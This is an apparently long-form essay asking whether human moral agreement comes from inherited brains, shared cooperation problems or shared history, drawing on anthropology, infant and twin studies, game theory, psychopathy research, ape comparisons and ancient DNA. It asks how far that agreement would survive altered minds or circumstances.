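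People would need a reason to punish those who merely failed to punish. In the model, the reason is that anyone who doesn't will be punished in turn, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd (2001) found this unsatisfactory. They showed that a slight tendency to copy the majority could also keep people punishing, because when nearly everyone complies, there is little to punish and punishers are barely worse off than anyone else.

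The model explains how a norm can last, but not how it becomes common. In the example, a harmful custom needs at least eight supporters among a rebel's ten companions, because seven punishers would impose a penalty of exactly 7 and give nobody a reason to comply. Competition between groups may also remove bad norms. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* accepts that punishment can stabilise even female genital cutting, but argues that competition favours norms that benefit the group. Groups can compete without violence, since people also copy successful groups or move to them.

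Whether useful norms have an advantage is disputed. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms of cooperation* presents a model in which harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on the burden of following it and not on its benefit.

Experiments also suggest that people will enforce a harmful norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which contributing to a common fund made both the contributor and the group poorer. Players still contributed more when they could punish one another. In a second experiment, most people thought that not contributing was socially inappropriate, perhaps because they were used to situations in which contributing helps.

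All of this concerns norms, and a person can obey a norm without valuing what it protects. But children learn what to approve of from the people around them, so if punishment keeps a norm in place for generations, people may well come to value what it protects.

### Can moral concern keep widening?

The end of legal slavery extended protection to people whom earlier societies had treated as outsiders. Philosophers disagree about how much further such concern can spread. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell use the term "evoconservative" for the view that evolved human nature sets tight limits. On this view, morality evolved because loyal groups did better than their rivals, so people can care deeply about their own group but can't care about everyone for long.

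Buchanan and Powell reply that this account of how morality evolved cannot explain some of the moral concern people already have. Many now accept duties to distant strangers, to people too disabled to return a favour, and to animals, though none of these makes a useful ally against a rival group. A theory that can't explain this existing concern is a poor guide to how much more is possible.

Buchanan and Powell propose instead that people have evolved to respond to their surroundings. They expect moral concern to narrow under conditions like those in which humans evolved, with physical danger, a high risk of infection, fierce competition between groups and no institutions for peaceful cooperation. Concern can spread where people have overcome these conditions. They therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good" and warn that its gains can disappear if the harsh conditions return.

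Critics can answer that this concedes much of the conservative case. If concern for outsiders lasts only among people who are safe and prosperous, it will tend to fail in wars, famines and epidemics, when it is needed most. The two sides now seem to disagree more about how long good conditions can last than about human psychology.

Prosperity does not seem to be enough, either. Income per person roughly doubled in both Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000, but attitudes to homosexuality changed more in Canada. This is consistent with Buchanan and Powell's view that inclusive morality needs favourable conditions, since they don't claim that such conditions always produce it. But a forecast of our descendants' values would need to consider their traditions as well as their wealth and safety.

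### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries that little now stops cultures from drifting in harmful directions. In *Our Big Oops*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that cultures stay adapted to their surroundings only if there are many of them and the badly adapted ones disappear. Three centuries ago, by his account, there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and their surroundings changed slowly. War, famine and disease struck often, and neighbours soon replaced any culture that went wrong.

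Hanson thinks all of this has reversed. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival, and a single elite culture influences nearly every country. Cultures seldom die, so the main remaining pressure comes from differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect. He cites falling birth rates as the clearest sign of trouble. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink, and insular religious groups such as the Amish to take over eventually. There are about 400,000 Amish, and if they kept doubling every twenty years, they would number about 13 billion in three centuries.

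Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean bad for a lineage's survival, not morally bad. The end of slavery could be moral progress whatever it did to birth rates. He argues that a culture has to survive to pass on any of its values.

Jackson and Medvedev's survey evidence only partly fits Hanson's picture of a single world culture. In *World Value Drift*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls the divergence between countries "mildly good news", since it means the rest of the world is not simply following the West. He still considers the variety far too small, and suspects that elites everywhere are closer to Western values than national averages suggest. Jackson and Medvedev did not compare elites with other people, so their results can't show whether he is right about this.

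Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a response written after an interview with Hanson, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts that collapse will follow. Hanson's forecast relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas. He cites a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results are not a forecast. In an interview quoted in the essay, Boyd and Richerson argue that scientific institutions and formal education have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics.

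A different reply, from research on competition between groups, is that selection can continue even though few cultures die, if people copy successful societies or move to them. Hanson answers that people do copy those with high status, but the signs of status may be drifting away from anything that helps a culture survive.

Hanson describes two kinds of drift, which have different implications for the argument from shared morals. One is a random walk, which could in principle take values anywhere. The other is a return to older human tendencies that farming cultures had suppressed. He suggests that people are becoming more like foragers as the pressures of farming life ease, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work and religion. If he is right, some of the largest recent changes in values come from inherited features of the human brain.

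## Why do societies agree: inherited brains, shared problems or shared history?

Hanson suggests that people are drifting back towards the habits of foragers. If so, something must have preserved those tendencies through thousands of years of farming, and he thinks it was the inherited brain. The argument from shared morals similarly relies on the inherited brain to explain the values societies agree on, but that agreement could have other causes.

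Curry and colleagues found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies they studied. People may have inherited brains that make them resent theft. They may instead have worked out that a group whose members can rob each other does better with a rule against theft. Or they may have learned the rule from ancestors, neighbours or conquerors. An ethnographer would record the same rule in each case, but what would have to change for the rule to disappear depends on which explanation is right.

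### The recombination argument

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that sexual reproduction forces people to share the complex parts of their psychology, even though they differ genetically. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection produced because it helped ancestors, or their relatives, to reproduce. A complex adaptation, such as the female reproductive system, needs thousands of genes that work together. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a large set of genes that only some people have will soon break up.

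Suppose a different moral psychology required 50 particular genes, and someone with one copy of each had a child with a partner who had none. The child would have a 1/2 chance of inheriting each gene. If the genes are inherited independently, the chance of inheriting all 50 is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. Even if 90% of people had each gene, only about one person in 200 (0.9⁵⁰) would have all 50.

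A gene that helps only when 49 others are present gives almost no advantage while the others are rare. Natural selection therefore has to build complex adaptations in small steps, and a gene must be nearly universal before others can depend on it. As a result, everyone has the same basic design. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but they all work in much the same way, and Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of minds. Even men and women mostly carry the same genes, and a switch on the Y chromosome determines which of two developmental programs becomes active.

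They also cite evidence that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within local populations, and only 7% between the groups traditionally called races. This evidence and the recombination argument make it unlikely that societies disagree about values because their members evolved different moral psychologies.

The argument does not cover traits that depend on a single gene, such as the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which spread among milk-drinking peoples. It also does not cover differences of degree. Tooby and Cosmides imagine an aggression mechanism that everyone has but that some people's genes make easier to trigger. Many small genetic changes could also shift how much someone cares about strangers compared with relatives, without disrupting anything else. This is a large gap, because countries differ more in how much weight they give to values than in which values they have.

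The argument also doesn't cover what people learn. People who share a mechanism need not share values, because the same mechanism can produce different results from different experiences. A female ant's diet determines whether she becomes a worker or a queen, though it cannot change her species. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that someone who has never had reason to suspect a partner may never have felt sexual jealousy, despite having the capacity for it. If they are right, a society that lacks some value may still have the mechanism behind it.

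The argument implies only that if a value depends on a complex adaptation, nearly everyone should have that adaptation. It takes other evidence to show that any moral value depends on one. The reasoning also applies only where genes mutate at random and mix in each generation. Tooby and Cosmides note that engineers who redesign a car change many parts together, and people who redesigned brains could do the same. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the argument to explain why humans resemble one another more than AI systems need to resemble humans.

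### What infants prefer

If some moral preferences are inborn, they might appear in infants too young to have learned them. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported an experiment in which infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered the infants the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

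Later experiments used other stories. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes one in which a puppet dropped its ball and another puppet either returned it or took it away. Five-month-olds tended to reach for the puppet that returned the ball, and three-month-olds tended to look at that puppet.

The ManyBabies consortium then repeated the hill experiment in 37 infant laboratories on five continents. In its report, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 149 of 302 infants (49%) chose the helper, which is what chance would produce. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the character that pushed it up. The researchers concluded that infants' preference for helpers either is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or does not exist.

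*Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 results from 4,036 infants, estimated that 64% prefer characters who help, comfort or act fairly. At that rate, about 193 of the 302 infants in the ManyBabies experiment would have chosen the helper, so chance can't easily explain why fewer did. ManyBabies showed the story on film, which may matter because the meta-analysis found different results for films and live shows. The meta-analysis also found smaller effects in larger studies. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although it found no evidence of this.

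Small failed replications are much weaker evidence. FORRT's *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, a record of attempts to repeat one of Hamlin and Wynn's experiments, includes a 2026 study of nine-month-olds in which 58% of 24 Norwegian infants and 57% of 30 Javanese infants preferred the helper. Neither figure differed significantly from chance, but even if 64% of all infants preferred helpers, a study of 24 would find a significant preference only about 18% of the time. The figures are similar in two very different societies, but the samples are too small to show that the preference is real in either.

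The infants in the hill experiments already had months of experience with people. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested five-day-olds. The newborns saw two animations side by side, one with a grey ball seeming to help another and one with a grey ball seeming to hinder another. They looked at the helping scene for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering scene for 30.1. When the ball being pushed was inert, looking times did not differ significantly. A first experiment, in which one ball approached or avoided the other, gave a similar result, as did a third that repeated the helping scene. In each experiment, 14 of 18 newborns looked longer at the friendlier scene.

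This would be striking evidence if it held up in larger samples. The combined rate of 78% is well above the 64% estimated for infants in general, so the rate will probably fall. Geraci and colleagues preregistered the third experiment, a replication, by publishing their plan in advance, but it had no control group because the lead researcher had moved universities and lost access to newborns.

Looking longer at something also does not necessarily mean approving of it. Infants might just like characters whose actions match those of others. The argument from shared morals does not require the inherited trait to be moral. But liking helpers is very different from respecting property or deferring to superiors, and even the most favourable infant results do not show that those rules are inborn.

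### What twins can show

Twin studies estimate genetic influence by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes may be the reason. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. The simplest calculation takes the correlation between identical twins, subtracts the correlation between fraternal twins, and doubles the result. If the correlations were 0.5 and 0.3, heritability would be 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 40%. The method assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, which critics dispute, according to *The genetic basis of music ability*.

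Studies disagree about how heritable moral values are. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports on research by the psychologist Timothy Bates with 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins in Australia. He estimated heritability at 58% for impartial beneficence, a commitment to increasing well-being without favouring anyone, and at 42% for willingness to harm some people for a greater good. But *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* reports that an earlier test, which used a questionnaire on moral foundations, found little genetic influence.

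Haidt, a founder of moral foundations theory, reviewed a draft of a twin study that reached this negative conclusion. In his review, which he published on the website for his book The Righteous Mind, he argued that the first wave of twin data had measurement problems that nobody could fix afterwards. Careless or ambiguous answers make all twins look less alike, which lowers heritability estimates. If half the variation in scores were noise, a true heritability of 50% would appear as 25%.

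Even a perfect heritability estimate would be of little use in explaining why people share a value. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, having two legs has a heritability of zero, because almost everyone is born with two and genes explain none of the differences in leg number. Legs still have a genetic basis. They add that selection tends to reduce heritable variation in traits that matter for reproduction, so high heritability may be a sign that a difference is not an adaptation. On this reasoning, Bates's figures are not evidence for universal values, nor would low figures count against them.

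Twin studies can also make culture look less important than it is. According to *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, genes typically account for 30–60% of the variation in psychological traits, and the environment that twins share for less than 15%. But if all the twins in a study grew up in Australia, a custom could shape every Australian's values without showing up in the results, because something the twins all have in common cannot explain the differences between them.

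Twin studies are more useful for forecasting how values might change. If genes partly explain why some people have more impartial concern than others, genetic change could make a whole population more or less impartial, even if everyone kept the same basic mental design.

### The same games without the same brains

Solutions to problems of cooperation need not be inherited. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) includes rules that people invented, such as letting one person cut and the other choose. Any group of agents that faces the same problems might therefore arrive at similar rules, even without human brains.

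Other animals provide some support for this. Curry and colleagues point out that many animals defer to prior possession. In a 1978 experiment, the zoologist Nicholas Davies studied male speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The male already in the patch always won. When Davies removed the winner and let the other male settle there, the outcome reversed. The butterflies presumably don't make moral judgments about possession, and they may not even be following a convention, since later researchers suggested that residents may win because the sun has warmed them.

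Preferences for helpful partners are less consistent across species. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* reports that these monkeys had no preference after watching the hill scene. It also cites studies in which chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous human to a selfish one, while cats did not. Horses are much more distantly related to humans than macaques are, so shared ancestry alone does not explain the pattern, and the tests differed too much to identify the cause.

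Reciprocity can succeed even among players that have no brains. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which computer programs played a repeated game against each other. In each round, two players who cooperated got 3 points each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. The winner was Tit for Tat, a simple program that cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

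This kind of reciprocity benefits players only if they are likely enough to meet again. Let w be the chance that the same two players meet for another round. Against Tit for Tat, a player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − w) points in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting when w is above 1/2, whatever kind of players they are.

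Alfano and Curry, whose software searched the records of 256 societies, accept that different mechanisms can produce the same morals. In a footnote, they write that their theory is "indifferent to what structures realize this function", and compare moral systems to the many kinds of eating utensils that do the same job. Innate feelings, inherited customs and deliberately built institutions could all perform the function. Yet Alfano and colleagues also predict, in the same article, that each type of morality will come from its own genetically distinct mechanism.

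The two statements are compatible if the prediction is a separate claim about how humans happen to be built. But then evidence for the general theory is not evidence for inherited mechanisms. For example, Curry and colleagues found that answers to a moral questionnaire fell into seven clusters that matched the seven rules. Either seven inherited mechanisms or seven kinds of social experience could produce these clusters.

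However, societies that face the same problem need not solve it in the same way. In the Hawk-Dove game, a rule that favours the latecomer is as stable as one that favours the possessor, and in Boyd and Richerson's model, punishment can keep almost any norm in place. If nearly all societies favour the possessor, something besides the structure of the game must explain why. It could be an inherited attachment to one's own things, or the practical advantage of already holding something and knowing how to use it.

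The players also have to be roughly equal in strength. Suppose one of the two people who wanted the fruit tree were so strong that they would always win unhurt. That person would get the tree's full value of 4 by fighting, whatever the other did, and would gain nothing by respecting the other's property. The game would then no longer favour the rule.

### Galton's problem

In 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies to the Anthropological Institute in London. The institute's president, Francis Galton, asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have copied a custom from each other or inherited it from a common ancestor. Researchers call this Galton's problem. If ten societies got a rule from the same source, they should count as closer to one case than ten when researchers judge whether people everywhere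 arrive at that rule.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose n societies fall into families of m societies each, and ρ measures how alike the members of a family are, from 0 for no more alike than unrelated societies to 1 for identical. The sample then carries about as much information as this many independent societies:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 60 societies in families of five and a ρ of 0.5, the result is 60/3, or 20.

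Careful sampling reduces the problem. Alfano and colleagues describe the 60 societies as a stratified random sample. To build such a sample, researchers divide the world into culture areas and choose a well-documented society at random from each, to avoid including many close neighbours. But societies in different culture areas can still share history. Austronesian peoples live as far apart as Madagascar and Easter Island, and Christianity and Islam have spread even further. By the time many ethnographers arrived, missionaries or colonial courts may already have been teaching people that theft is wrong.

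Researchers can also correct for common descent with a family tree of languages, as Watts and colleagues did for human sacrifice, but this method needs some societies with the trait and some without it. If every society has a rule, researchers cannot tell from the tree whether they all kept it from a common ancestor or invented it repeatedly. They also cannot estimate ρ for a trait that never varies, so Galton's problem is hardest to solve for true universals.

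Ancient inheritance alone is still unlikely to explain a universal rule. Suppose a group took a rule with them when they left Africa 50,000 years ago, and each society descended from them had a 1-in-1,000 chance per generation of losing it for good. After 2,000 generations, only about 14% of these societies (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) would still have the rule. For 95% to keep it, the chance of loss per generation would have to be below about one in 39,000. Customs usually seem easier to lose than that. Some peoples lost the ability to start a fire, and the Northern Aché seem to have lost their lullabies.

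A society that lost a rule could relearn it from its neighbours, which would help the rule survive. But if a rule lasted for 50,000 years almost everywhere, something else probably helped sustain it, such as an inherited disposition or a recurring need. Recent spread is a more serious alternative explanation, because religions and empires have needed only centuries to carry rules across continents.

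### How the explanations combine

The best explanation may differ from value to value. Inheritance is most convincing as an explanation of care for kin, because Hamilton's rule explains why the motive would evolve and biologists can specify the cues of relatedness that people respond to. Property fits the shared-problems explanation well, because possession settles disputes even among animals with very different brains. History probably matters most for purity, which varies widely between countries and is closely associated with religion.

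Most values probably have several causes. Children may inherit a readiness to learn whatever norms surround them. The problems a society faces may determine which norms last, and its history may determine which of several workable norms it has. Culture can also change which genes spread. The gene for digesting milk spread because some peoples had taken up dairying, and a long-lasting moral rule could in principle favour genes that make it easier to follow.

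An essay published by ProSocial World compares universal moral intuitions to anchors on the seabed, and each society's norms to buoys chained to them. The buoys move with wind and tide, but only as far as their chains allow. The analogy fits the evidence for universal themes with local variations, but it rests on the assumption that the intuitions are inborn. It also doesn't specify how far norms can move from them, which slavery and human sacrifice suggest is sometimes very far.

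To predict whether a shared value will last, it helps to know if any one of its causes is enough to sustain it or all of them are needed. People might condemn theft because they resent it or because they can see that everyone gains from a rule against it. If either reason is enough, the rule could survive the loss of the other. But if people hold a value only because they both inherit a readiness to learn it and grow up among others who teach it, losing either would end it. We can't tell which is true from the fact that societies agree, because every society on record has had human brains, common problems and some shared history.

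The table below shows what each explanation would predict if it were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Descendants with altered brains | Descendants in altered circumstances | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited brains | Values change if the alteration affects the brain systems that support them | The underlying dispositions persist, though people may express them differently | No reason to expect human values unless developers reproduce the relevant systems |
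| Shared problems | Values persist if descendants still gain from cooperating with others of similar power | Values weaken when the problem they solve disappears | Similar rules are likely among systems that depend on others and expect to meet them again |
| Shared history | Values persist if descendants can still learn them from earlier generations | Values persist while people keep passing them on, and diverge when groups lose contact | Similar values are possible if the systems learn from human culture |

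## How much agreement would survive changes to the human brain and way of life?

Researchers have compared hundreds of ways of life, but the people in the samples of 60, 186 and 256 societies all had nearly the same evolved brain architecture. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about what minds with a different architecture would value.

### What comparing cultures leaves out

Let V(a, c) be how strongly people with architecture a, living in circumstances c, hold some value. Circumstances include wealth, upbringing, tradition and everything else that people do not inherit biologically. Then

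V(a, c) = m + A(a) + C(c) + I(a, c)

Here m is the overall average, A is the effect of architecture and C is the effect of circumstances. The last term, I, is their interaction, which allows the same circumstances to affect different brains differently. Now take two human societies, both with architecture h, in circumstances c₁ and c₂. The difference between them is

V(h, c₁) − V(h, c₂) = [C(c₁) − C(c₂)] + [I(h, c₁) − I(h, c₂)]

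The brain architecture term A(h) is the same in both societies, so it cancels when we compare them. However many societies we compare, we learn only how circumstances affect people with human brains.

Suppose concern for strangers, on a scale from 0 to 10, averages 4 in dangerous human societies and 6 in safe ones. Minds with an altered architecture might score 1 and 3 in the same settings, because the alteration lowers concern by 3 everywhere, or 1 and 9, because safety affects them more. An anthropologist who could study only humans would record 4 and 6 in either case, so comparing human societies can show how safety affects humans' concern for strangers, but not how it would affect that of altered minds.

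Evidence about how changes to the brain would affect moral agreement has to come from minds that are built differently. Twin studies are a start, because living people differ slightly in their genes, but they cover only differences that already exist. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) found that genes explained almost none of the variation in how much people trust others. A change to the brain that nobody has today could still make people far more or far less trusting.

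### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and disregard for rules. It is probably the best-studied case in which people with unusual emotional responses also care about different things.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% have psychopathy. The figure was only 1.2% in studies that used the standard checklist. An interviewer scores 20 traits on this checklist, and a total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, because most evidence suggests that psychopathy is an extreme degree of ordinary personality traits and not a separate kind of mind.

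Genes seem to explain much of the variation in callous-unemotional traits, which include a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) studied 8,958 pairs of twins whose mothers rated them at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16, in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*. Heritability was 76.5% for a child's starting level and 43.6% for how the traits changed with age. Mothers may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, which would inflate these estimates. But *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* notes that studies of adolescents and adults also find moderate to high heritability, with little or no effect of a shared upbringing.

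People in very different societies recognise the pattern of behaviour called psychopathy. The anthropologist Jane Murphy reported in *Psychiatric labeling in cross-cultural perspective* (1976) that Yupik speakers in Alaska had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who keeps lying, cheating and stealing although he knows what he should do. The Yoruba of Nigeria had a similar term. Nobody knows whether psychopathy is equally common everywhere, since the samples behind the 4.5% prevalence estimate came from only seven Western countries, according to *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*.

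The Yupik word suggests that such people know the rules but don't care about them, and experiments partly support this. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis that found only a small link between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgements. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found that the traits affected what people would choose to do but not what they judged to be right. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that psychopathy is consistently associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms in dilemmas.

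The emotional difference may be quite specific. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected those about physically hurting them. This fits other evidence that people with psychopathy respond weakly to signs of fear.

These findings suggest that a fairly small change to the brain could remove one kind of concern and leave knowledge of the norms intact. However, the individuals studied live among people who mostly do feel guilt, and who teach and enforce the norms. Nobody has observed a society in which nearly everyone is psychopathic, so it is unclear whether such a society would still have norms against cruelty.

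### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives. They split from each other between one and two million years ago, and the Congo River has kept them apart. Researchers have often contrasted warlike chimpanzees with peaceful bonobos. Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of their own and neighbouring groups, while no one has reported a bonobo killing another. According to *The founder sociality hypothesis*, bonobos also cooperated more successfully than chimpanzees in experiments, especially when one animal could monopolise the food.

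Wild chimpanzees and bonobos differ in their circumstances as well as their brains. Bonobos have a larger and more reliable food supply, which allows females to stay together and form alliances against aggressive males. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* notes that male aggression also varies between chimpanzee communities, which suggests that food supply affects it directly.

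Chimpanzees and bonobos live in more similar circumstances in zoos than in the wild. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,243 acts of aggression in 9 zoo groups of chimpanzees and 13 of bonobos, and found no overall difference between the species. Depending on the researchers' assumptions, the data were 2.7 to 7.4 times as probable if the species had the same rate of aggression as if they had different rates.

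The species did differ in who attacked whom. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos also attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did.

Groups of the same species also varied a great deal. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* reports similar variation in how well animals tolerate one another while feeding. Such variation may explain why two studies of wild males, both cited by Bryon and colleagues, reached opposite conclusions. In one, bonobos at Kokolopori were about three times as aggressive as chimpanzees at Gombe. In the other, chimpanzees at Kalinzu physically attacked each other more often than bonobos at Wamba.

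Unlike a comparison of cultures, the zoo study varies the architecture and keeps the circumstances similar. It suggests that more than a million years of separate evolution changed relations between the sexes but not the total amount of aggression. If human architecture changed by a similar amount, people might disagree with us about who should defer to whom but still quarrel as often as we do. This is a guess by analogy, because neither ape species states moral rules and each zoo group has its own history.

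### How fast do human brains change unaided?

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the last 18,000 years. They searched for gene variants that had steadily become more or less common, beyond what migration and chance would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where natural selection had almost certainly acted.

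Most psychological traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. Researchers add these effects together in a polygenic score, which predicts part of the variation in a trait among people today. Over 10,000 years, the average score fell by 0.74 standard deviations for schizophrenia and by 0.63 for bipolar disorder. It rose by 0.74 for performance on intelligence tests and by 1.12 for household income.

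These results show that selection can shift genes that affect the brain within a few hundred generations. They do not show that ancient people became saner or cleverer, because the scores come from modern industrial societies and include one for household income, which people in the Bronze Age did not have. Akbari and colleagues could not tell which ancient traits selection had favoured, and none of the 12 traits they highlight is a moral value.

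Selection can change direction. In Iceland, it lowered the genetic score for years of schooling during the last century, although that score had risen over the long run. Akbari and colleagues point out that if selection had been this strong and steady for tens of thousands of years, human populations would differ at many more places in the genome than they do. They attribute only about 2% of the changes in variant frequency to selection in a consistent direction.

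Migration can also change a population's genes. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* links the difference in height between northern and southern Europeans to ancestry from steppe herders, not to selection. Most such research covers Europe, but in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 clear signs of selection.

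A change of 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years is slow compared with changes in norms. At that rate, a score would move by about 0.013 standard deviations in 174 years, the time between Britain's ban on its slave trade and the last legal abolition of slavery. Unaided evolution is therefore unlikely to change human values much over the next few centuries.

Even a moderate shift in a trait over many millennia could matter, because it changes the number of people at the extremes. Suppose psychopathic traits follow a bell curve, and the top 1.2% of people count as psychopathic. If the whole population moved 0.74 standard deviations towards psychopathy, about 6.5% would be above the same threshold. This is only an illustration, since none of these studies found that psychopathic traits have changed in this way, and a shift in a polygenic score need not produce an equal shift in the trait.

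Deliberate change could be much faster. People might change the brain's architecture within a generation by selecting or editing their children's genes, or by copying a brain and altering the copy.

### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin considered a far larger change in *The Descent of Man*, in a passage quoted in Secular Frontier's *Do the Bee Police Enforce God's Law?*. He wrote that if people were reared under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin still expected these people to have a conscience, because he thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire one if it became as intelligent as humans.

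Darwin imagined people reared like bees. Rearing alone would change only their circumstances, but his argument was about instincts, so he was also imagining a different brain architecture. These people would keep one of the seven cooperative rules, loyalty to the group, but would often break the rule of helping kin.

Darwin argued in The Descent of Man that if people were raised under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely want a milder way to control population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had resorted to killing infant girls.

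In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) suggests that if humans had evolved more like lions, men would often feel called upon to kill children who were not their own, and the mothers would not hold it against them. She also suggests that if humans had evolved more like social insects, they might value their own survival only as far as it helped the community.

Street argues that natural selection gave people simple tendencies rather than complete moral judgements. She thinks these tendencies, such as feeling that a child in danger calls for protection, then influenced what people came to believe on reflection. In her view, culture and upbringing probably explain most of the differences between people's judgements, even though evolution had a large influence on what those judgements have in common. The cancelling term in the equation represents the same point.

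Street uses the argument against moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. If evolution shaped our values independently of such truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if most of our values were correct. A realist could answer that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised the truth. Street replies that it is simpler to suppose that caring for children and returning favours helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not any moral truth required it.

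One objection is that people can correct their inherited tendencies by reasoning, so bee-people and lion-people might eventually reach the same conclusions as we do. Street answers that people can only assess some of their values by relying on others, so reasoning always starts from values they already have. This is a good reason to doubt that reasoning would make all minds agree, but it does not show that minds with different starting values never reach the same conclusions. Lion-like people who loved their own children and could imagine another parent's grief might come to condemn the killings.

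The philosopher Larry Arnhart, in a reply that Secular Frontier recommends, argues that the worry that morality is specific to one species assumes a cosmic moral order, which he rejects. If he is right, the bee-people would not be mistaken. But their values would still be very different from ours, and that difference is what matters in forecasting our descendants' values.

### The seven problems in altered circumstances

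Future people might instead keep the human brain but live in circumstances that no society has faced. If moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation, a rule should weaken once the problem it solves disappears. The table applies this reasoning to four changes: the end of families, scarcity, mortality, and rough equality of power. The entries are deductions from the theory, not observations.

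| Rule | The problem exists while | What would remove or weaken the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Help kin | Some people depend on relatives for care | The end of families |
| Help your group | People gain by following a common plan | None of the four changes |
| Reciprocate | People need things from others whom they expect to meet again | Abundance, or one side able to take what it wants |
| Be brave | Rivals want the same thing and a fight could hurt both | Abundance, fights that do no lasting harm, or rivals too unequal to fight |
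| Respect superiors | The weaker of two rivals would lose by fighting | Abundance, or fights that do no lasting harm |
| Divide disputed resources | Rivals want the same thing and neither can safely take it all | Abundance, or great inequality of power |
| Respect property | Fighting for a thing costs more than the thing is worth | Abundance, fights that do no lasting harm, or great inequality of power |

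If institutions raised all children and nobody knew who their relatives were, people could not follow a rule to favour their relatives. But the motive behind that rule could survive. People recognise kin by cues such as a shared childhood, so children with human brains would probably become attached to those they grew up with.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that if nature supplied everyone with everything they could want, nobody would have thought of property or justice. Future wealth might end most disputes over food and goods, but some things would stay scarce. Only one person can hold the highest rank, and nobody can give undivided attention to everyone who wants it. Rules about rivalry would therefore apply to fewer things but still have some use, as would returning favours.

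Ending death would add little to people's reason to reciprocate. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperating with a Tit for Tat player is the better choice if the chance of meeting again is above 1/2. Two people who meet every year, each with a 1% annual risk of dying, already have about a 98% chance (0.99²) of meeting again if nothing else separates them.

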